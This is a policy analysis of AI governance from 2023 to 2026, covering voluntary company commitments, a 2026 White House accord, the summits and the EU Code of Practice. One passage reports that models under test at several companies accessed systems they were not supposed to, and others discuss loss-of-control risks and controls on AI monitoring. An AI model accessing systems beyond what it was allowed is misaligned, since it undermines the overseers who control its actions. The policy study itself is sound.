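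By December 2026 most of the Act applied, and the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It had not yet requested technical standards for those models, so the Code remained the main guide to compliance. For high-risk systems, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission requested in 2023. If the others are still missing as December 2027 approaches, companies will be able to make the same reasonable argument for another delay.

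## Who wrote the voluntary commitments and who attended the summits

A company that refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice still had to obey the AI Act. No comparable law stood behind the promises that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024 and to President Trump in September 2026. A company that signed risked little more than embarrassment if it broke its word. (The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false promise might have legal consequences, but that is a slow and uncertain way to enforce a safety measure.)

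### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models' weights (the trained parameters), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The Biden administration said it had secured these commitments, but it didn't publish the drafts, so outsiders can't tell which sentences the companies wrote.

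The companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release that March. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information, and within a week they founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. Promising to do what a company already planned to do requires no extra work at first, though it may make stopping more awkward later.

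*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House changed which models the commitments covered when eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House published both versions. The July text covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the best one the company itself had made.

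Whoever asked for the change, the September text was stricter than the July text for companies behind the leaders. Suppose the industry's best model scores 90 on some test and a smaller company's best scores 60. A new model from the smaller company that scores 75 would be covered by the September text but not the July text. Few of the new signatories, which included Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, were building models to rival GPT-4, so most of them would have promised very little under the July wording.

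The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Biden's executive order of October 2023 seemed to begin that regulation by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results and how they protected their weights. But AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the order mostly instructed the government itself. Trump ended the reporting duties when he revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments remained in place because nobody had withdrawn them.

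### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues also made the most thorough check of whether the companies kept the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

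The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, led by OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the team suspects that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

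Some promises did far better than others:

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies got the points automatically because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks |
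| Share non-public information with the government (one indicator) | 13% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic, through their testing agreements with the US safety institute |

(The paper gives the figure for weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Its scores for individual companies imply 17%.)

A zero means that the team found no public proof that a company kept its promise, though the company may still have kept it. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and a company has a good reason not to reveal how it protects its weights from theft. It has no such reason to keep rewards secret, since nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of. The 34% for rewards is therefore probably more damaging to the companies than the 17% for protecting weights.

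The scoring was also generous in places. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something contradictory, because they found no better standard in the text. They came to doubt whether promises this broad mean much.

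The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but this also advertises the models, so they might have published it anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that describes what it did and how that differed from its earlier plans. The White House did not ask for such reports or create a way to monitor the commitments.

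An *MIT Technology Review* article on the commitments' first anniversary had reached similar conclusions using a different method. Its reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting.

### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

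The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The 16 signatories included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates as well as the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. In it, the company would state which risks it considered intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model.

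Leading companies had already written such documents. Anthropic published one in September 2023, drawing on work by the non-profit evaluator now called METR. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. British officials had also included the approach among the nine safety practices they asked companies about in 2023. The central promise at Seoul therefore required almost nothing new from three of the most advanced developers, but it did require something new from the others.

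The governments' deadline prompted Meta, Amazon and Microsoft to publish their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI published only a draft, and some signatories, including Mistral, published nothing in time. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without detailed safety information, which it published weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Both sides had a case, because the signatories had promised transparency without setting a date for it.

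Parts of the Seoul text later became law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice that make the most capable models commit to do the same. This is probably the clearest route from a company's own document to a legal duty. It may not have taken any lobbying, because a legislator could read Anthropic's framework online and decide it was a good idea. The companies also kept the most valuable part of the arrangement, since SB 53 requires developers to disclose their danger thresholds but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

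### The accord of September 2026

Much more is known about who wrote the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to use it.) The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

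Ashley Gold first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat together at a state dinner for China's president the week before. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump, while Huang gathered support. Five people described Zuckerberg to Politico as the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text.

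A chief executive drafted a national safety agreement in about a week, and the published accounts mention only executives and politicians. A policy team that answers a consultation may wait months to learn whether one sentence was kept. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but it risked much less with the national agreement, which has no penalties and which Trump called only "morally binding".

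Stan also reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. Both companies had signed in 2023 and at Seoul.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) details the four layers of control described in the accord. The accord came with no timetable, but the White House and the companies added dates in December.

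| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use; stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
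| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (CP24, 2026) that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covered or had promised to. OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024, and Anthropic had offered outside evaluators ongoing access to its work two weeks earlier. The passage on hacking was newer and addressed a problem that had already occurred. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models under test had accessed systems they were not supposed to.

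The four layers don't include Amodei's proposal for the leading companies to limit the speed of development. He signed the accord anyway and told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Outside experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The public seems to have been closer to the sceptics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, reported in The Straits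 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The same story reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Donations that large may well help a company get access to the discussions, but they don't explain the wording, since the person who drafted it works for a rival.

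### Who oversees the accord

Trump told reporters at the signing that he was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety and would soon name someone to lead White House policy on AI. Within a week he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The other groups could comment only after the companies had agreed on the text.

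The White House's AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund Leading the Future. Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, doubted the companies' motives for requesting an antitrust exemption. The companies are therefore dealing with some officials who are sympathetic to the industry and at least one who is harder to win over.

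After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the White House cancelled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026). The accord remained in place, and on 3 December members of the force met the six companies and agreed on the dates in the table, which the White House then published.

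The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises are still voluntary and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing a team, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a plan. The wording on board committees is even softer, with companies saying they "will aim to" have them meet, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

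### Other private negotiations in 2026

Another voluntary arrangement followed in June of that year, when Trump signed an executive order on government access to advanced models before release. A draft from May had proposed a review period of 90 days, and the signed order allowed 30. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, said Trump had been due to sign the stricter version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from Sacks. If that is right, it is a better example of influence than most, because the draft, the objection and the change are all on record, and the objection came between the other two. Even so, it is hard to separate the companies' influence from that of Sacks, who opposed such rules himself.

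In August the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework private and that this annoyed smaller AI companies. Start-ups have trouble preparing for rules they can't read, so secrecy can protect large companies from competition even if the rules are lenient.

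Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also discussing a standards body for the AI industry. The talks began before Amodei called for coordination in his 12 September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The accord later committed its signatories to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety, work that such a body could take on.

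Companies commonly write technical standards, and the Frontier Model Forum already publishes reports on how to carry out the frameworks promised at Seoul. But if the three companies both write the standards and pay the auditors who apply them, the auditors' independence won't help much, because an honest auditor can only check a company against the standard it is given. Yew and Judge's comparison with credit-rating agencies fits this arrangement better than it fitted the voluntary frameworks of 2023. Smaller developers could also have to pass tests designed around a larger rival's products.

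A body that also gave votes to universities, insurers, small developers and government testers might produce standards that legislators could adopt with confidence.

### Who was in the room at the summits

The British government's list of participants for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 had about 40 companies and industry bodies, and slightly more universities, research institutes and civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, one of the industry's best-known critics. The list was balanced by number, but many of the non-company places went to academics and to organisations that specialise in advanced AI.

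More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak just before the summit. They called it a "missed opportunity" and complained that it was a closed event that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected to its focus on the dangers of the most advanced models.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments met about ten leading companies without most of the other participants. They agreed that governments should have a role in testing advanced models before release. This is the best evidence from any of the summits that attendance mattered, because the governments could not have tested unreleased models without the companies' consent. The companies may not have needed to attend in person to give that consent, but without the meeting it would probably have taken longer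 to get it from all of them.

The Seoul summit was smaller, and its leaders met online. The governments announced the companies' main contribution, the safety commitments, on the first day, so any bargaining over the wording must have happened earlier.

The Paris summit in February 2025 was much larger and more varied, with participants from more than 100 countries and sessions on jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. President Macron also used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France, much of it from foreign investors, and a new foundation called Current AI started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies. These deals didn't depend on the summit's declaration, and a company that came to discuss a data centre may not have cared much what was in it.

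After the Paris summit, Amodei called it a missed opportunity and complained that it had paid too little attention to the speed and risks of AI development. The unions had called Bletchley a missed opportunity for the opposite reason, because they thought it too concerned with advanced AI. Amodei was one of the best-connected chief executives in the industry, and he attended the Paris summit but still didn't get the one he wanted. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which suggests that governments had more control over the result than any company did.

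The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, was larger than the previous summits and included a public exhibition. Leading developers made further voluntary promises there to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. The languages promise reflects the host's priorities, since many Indians would benefit from models that work as well in Tamil or Bengali as in English. Sharing statistics was easier for Anthropic, which had been publishing usage figures for its models for a year.

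Across the four summits, governments' influence on companies is easier to show than companies' influence on the texts governments wrote. Several companies published their safety policies before Bletchley because Britain asked them to, and several more published frameworks to meet a deadline set at the Seoul summit. The chance to appear beside a prime minister gives executives a reason to offer policies or commitments. Companies may also have influenced the declarations in talks before the summits, but governments don't publish records of those talks.

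Britain plans to try again in 2027, when it will chair the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The companies' existing promises also cover disclosure and independent checks, so their policy teams will have text ready to suggest.

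### Do promises delay laws or prepare them?

Critics think voluntary commitments give officials an excuse not to legislate, and the accord is a good example for them. Basu describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures, and the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The timing also suited executives, who could use an agreement made before the election to argue that no law was needed. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that they were already preparing for a Democratic Congress.

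But the Trump administration opposed new rules long before Zuckerberg wrote his draft. To show that the accord delayed a law, critics would need to find legislators who were ready to vote for one and changed their minds. The 2023 commitments didn't stop Biden from issuing his executive order three months later or California from passing SB 53.

The more favourable view is that voluntary commitments let everyone try out a rule before it becomes compulsory. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which listed the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of an existing safety framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the blueprint in June 2026, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. According to the accord itself, it may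 eventually "make sense to codify these steps".

These two views are partly compatible, because a company that expects a law eventually would like it to arrive late and resemble what the company already does, and a voluntary commitment can help with both. That isn't necessarily bad for the public, since a modest law that passes, such as SB 53, may do more good than a strict one that the governor vetoes.

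But a trial is only useful if someone records the results. Nobody monitored the 2023 commitments, and when Wang's team tried to score them two years later, much of the wording was too vague to apply consistently. Courts could hardly have enforced a law that copied it. The Seoul commitments were a better trial, because anyone could read the frameworks and compare them. The accord could be better still, since outside auditors will examine how the companies' controls work in practice. But the auditors will report to each company's own board, so Congress may need a subpoena to learn from their reports in 2027.

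## How present harms and possible future harms entered official documents

Officials design tests, budgets and legal duties around the dangers named in their documents, so companies have good reason to care which dangers are included. The dangers named in British, European and American documents have changed several times since 2021, and in one case the companies' written request for the change has become public.

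### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Others, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, had no obvious stake in AI companies. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

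The one-sentence statement mentions no present harm. The press release calls it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, but politicians quoted the statement and not the release. The statement also proposes no particular policy, which is probably why so many people could sign it. An executive could sign it without accepting any law, and an official could cite it in support of almost any policy.

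Sunak quoted the sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the Bletchley summit. He said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks. The companies' warnings mattered to him, or at least he expected them to persuade his audience. He used them to justify a state institute to test models, because he didn't want companies "marking their own homework". But he also said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Amodei made much the same argument against SB 1047 a year later.

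### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

British officials had taken possible future harms from AI seriously before the AI companies' chief executives came to Downing Street. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, includes a short section on the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with broad human-level abilities that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The strategy also covers deepfakes, biased decisions and threats to privacy.

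On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". This was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. The extinction statement came out six days later.

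The government also adopted some of the companies' vocabulary. In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, defined frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". That month, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained that "frontier model" was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

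The UK government's introductory paper for the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), then defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government acknowledged building on definitions from companies and civil society. The word "match" partly addresses Strait's complaint, because it means the definition includes the best models already on sale.

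Nearly the same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration and in the EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities", so an industry association seems to have supplied much of the Act's definition, perhaps without lobbying for it. Lawyers often reuse definitions, and there is no public evidence that a company asked the EU for this one.

The introductory paper also set out two risks for the summit to concentrate on: misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a biological attack, and loss of control of advanced systems. The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other bodies, such as the OECD, to avoid duplicating their work. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said nobody had done in-depth work solely on the frontier. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin, disagreed. Its *AI Safety Summit* pointed to many well-funded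 organisations working on frontier risks, often with connections to technology companies.

| Document | Present harms | Possible future harms |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Bias, loss of privacy, deepfakes, targeted misinformation | General AI with unintended goals; other catastrophic risks |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Extinction |
| Summit introduction, October 2023 | Misinformation and discrimination, left to other bodies | Biological and cyber attacks, loss of control; mass automation, left to other bodies |
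| Discussion paper, October 2023 | Bias in hiring, lending and health care; false content; scams | Job losses, new weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Bias, threats to privacy, deceptive content | Misuse and loss of control, with "catastrophic" harm possible |

The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, is the most balanced of these documents. It discusses bias at length, describes loss of control as "hypothetical and hotly disputed" and notes the argument that such worries distract from present harms. It also warns that a few companies could dominate the market and that competition could lead them to neglect safety. A company's policy team is unlikely to have suggested either point. The eight outside reviewers included Bengio and a Google DeepMind researcher, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known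 for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU then agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration calls bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important" and research on frontier risks "especially urgent", but it does not mention extinction. The signatories welcomed work already under way elsewhere on present harms, but their own agenda, which included safety testing and a research network, was about frontier AI.

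The summit itself also discussed present harms. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, its discussions covered four kinds of risk, including the spread of AI through society. People worried about present harms had begun to use the language of catastrophe. In the summaries published by the UK government (2023), the group discussing AI's spread through society described an "existential threat to democracy".

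President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs as risks alongside threats to national security, and it had sections on civil rights and workers. American officials had talked to the same leading companies, so the companies' influence can't fully explain the British government's choice of a narrower agenda.

### Executives, academics and philanthropists

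Some critics attribute officials' interest in catastrophe to a philanthropic network. In October 2023 Politico reported on Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes.

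*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such staff. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

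Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the number of fellows doesn't show what they changed. Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers would have restricted the companies considerably.

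The Examiner also reports that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a private meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week, almost certainly Biden's order. RAND had received Open Philanthropy grants, so this is some evidence that the funder indirectly influenced an official document. But Matheny had a reason to emphasise his organisation's influence, as Google did when it claimed to have delayed the ePrivacy Regulation. Even if RAND did help to shape the order, the order still covered discrimination and jobs.

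The network also helped fund the organisation behind the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records another $4 million in April 2023, the month before the statement. Both grants supported the center's general operations, but they don't explain why Hinton or McKibben signed.

David Sacks has attacked the same funder from the opposite direction. According to Fortune (2025), he claims that Open Philanthropy bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI and that its "propaganda money" changed the American debate. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is real, but it was about as wide in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when Ipsos asked a similar question and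 the figures were 78% and 35%.

Sacks thinks the money encouraged regulation, while the critics in Politico's report feared it would delay regulation that mattered. Both could be right if the fellows favoured some rules and neglected others, but neither side has shown that any particular text would have been different without the money.

The possible sources of the framing overlap too much to separate. Executives and professors signed the same sentence, and a charity that had received money from Open Philanthropy published it. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A British official who worried about loss of control in 2023 might have heard about it from DeepMind, one of Russell's lectures or a colleague. The 2021 strategy shows that the government was already concerned before the meeting with chief executives, but the meeting may have made the concern more urgent.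 To find out, researchers would need drafts and emails showing, for example, who proposed the words "existential threats" for the joint statement.

### Discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice

Campaigners obtained lobbying papers from the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, so some of the documents missing in the British case are available for the EU. The second draft, from December 2024, divided risks into two groups. Makers of the most capable models had to identify and reduce "systemic risks", including nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. They could choose whether to address the second group, which included risks to democracy and the environment.

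Google and Microsoft both asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording in the papers they sent to member states. The companies may have coordinated, or both may have copied a trade association's text. The third draft, in March 2025, made this change and kept loss of control on the mandatory list.

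Under the third draft of the Code, a company had to look for discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced abilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to the Commission about the loophole. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting process, but other groups stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

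The final Code of July 2025 kept the companies' change. It names four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code gives discrimination as an example. A company therefore has to consider discrimination and explain its conclusions to the AI Office. But if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, it doesn't have to assess that risk further, whereas it must always assess the risk of cyberattacks.

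The mandatory list includes more immediate risks as well as distant catastrophes. Criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks by 2025, and manipulation is close to the British discussion paper's concerns about false content. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) reports that civil society groups saw improvements in the final version but were still dissatisfied.

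By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is some of the best evidence of company influence on an AI policy. Two companies requested a specific change in writing, and the drafters made it in the next draft. The evidence does not prove that the request caused the change, because the drafters also had a legal reason to make it.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can discriminate. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental recruiting tool in the 2010s after finding that it marked down women's CVs. Guiding someone through making a biological weapon requires much more advanced abilities, so it fits the definition better. The Act also deals with discrimination elsewhere, in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A lawyer with no sympathy for Google could have moved discrimination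 to the optional list for these reasons.

But the same definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble mentions "harmful bias and discrimination" when it discusses systemic risks. Thousands of employers can now use the same model, so a single bias could affect applicants across the whole job market, which Amazon's tool could not have done. The rules on high-risk uses are now delayed until December 2027. Until then, people who suspect an AI system rejected them unfairly have to rely mainly on older equality and privacy laws.

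The preamble also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Wording from a summit text with no legal force thus helped to describe the risks in a binding law. A policy team that can influence a declaration may therefore also influence later legislation.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

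Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that frightened people forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about officials, because they have limited time, while a survey participant can be "very concerned" about every risk at once. For example, the British government invited about 100 participants to a two-day summit and told them in advance which two risks the summit would focus on.

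The experiments also measured people's reactions to only a few headlines, while officials may hear the same message from companies, advisers and donors for years. Researchers could better imitate the choice officials face by asking participants to divide a fixed budget between testing for weapons and auditing hiring software. They could also count how much time parliamentary committees spent on each subject before and after the extinction statement.

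Even the amount of attention officials give to AI isn't completely fixed. Britain put £100 million into its AI taskforce, and without the worry about catastrophe, ministers might never have spent that money on discrimination instead. Sunak also promised that the new institute would examine bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. To show that present harms lost out, critics would need to find work that officials stopped or never started because of the summit.

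### Competition and national security

In 2025 officials gave less attention to both kinds of harm and more to competition and national security. At the Paris summit that February, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted Europe to be a leading AI continent. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the Commission had largely stopped talking about fundamental rights and begun talking about a global race. Marcelin and Apraxine describe the difficulty this caused for the Code of Practice, whose drafters were turning the AI Act into detailed rules while the Commission was trying to simplify them.

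The Paris declaration emphasised inclusion and sustainability. Britain refused to sign it, partly because the declaration did too little on national security, and renamed its safety institute a few days later. In September, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still argued that the people most concerned about the distant future received outsized resources because their ideas suited Silicon Valley. But AlgorithmWatch also said it took long-term risks seriously. By then, many governments were paying less attention to both catastrophic risks and discrimination.

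In the United States, the July 2025 AI Action Plan reduced attention to present harms more than to possible future ones. It recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guide to managing AI risks, but kept tests for biological and cyber threats as a matter of national security. An official could therefore support much of the same testing as in 2023 without using the language of AI safety. The plan still covered some present harms, including fake evidence in court and the effects of AI on workers.

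California wrote catastrophic risk into state law with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September. The law defines such a risk partly by casualty and damage thresholds. Anthropic later put the same thresholds in its draft bill, probably copying them from the law. SB 53 covers harm from weapons of mass destruction, from serious crimes, such as cyberattacks, that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and from models that evade control. These dangers are close to those the British government chose for the Bletchley summit.

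Catastrophic risk returned to official U.S. documents in September 2026 when President Trump, despite calling talk of risks to humanity a hoax, signed an accord that covered alignment and hacking by AI models. None of the accord's four layers of control deals specifically with discrimination or copyright. In Britain, Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is also about human control of AI.

The attack on Hugging Face that summer was a present harm by any definition, and it gave officials a reason to act on loss of control. The companies' executives spent that September warning about catastrophe, which may have contributed to the change, but officials would have had a reason to act even without those warnings.

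## Who sets the agenda of the safety institutes

The British and American safety institutes turn lists of dangers into tests, and they depend on companies for much of what they need to run those tests. A company could therefore influence their work without asking for anything. For example, testers might want six weeks with a new model, including a version without safeguards, but be offered only ten days with the version the company plans to sell. They would probably run hacking exercises they have already built, which a computer can score, and leave a slow study of how the model affects people who talk to it every day out of the year's work, even though nobody at the company objected to it.

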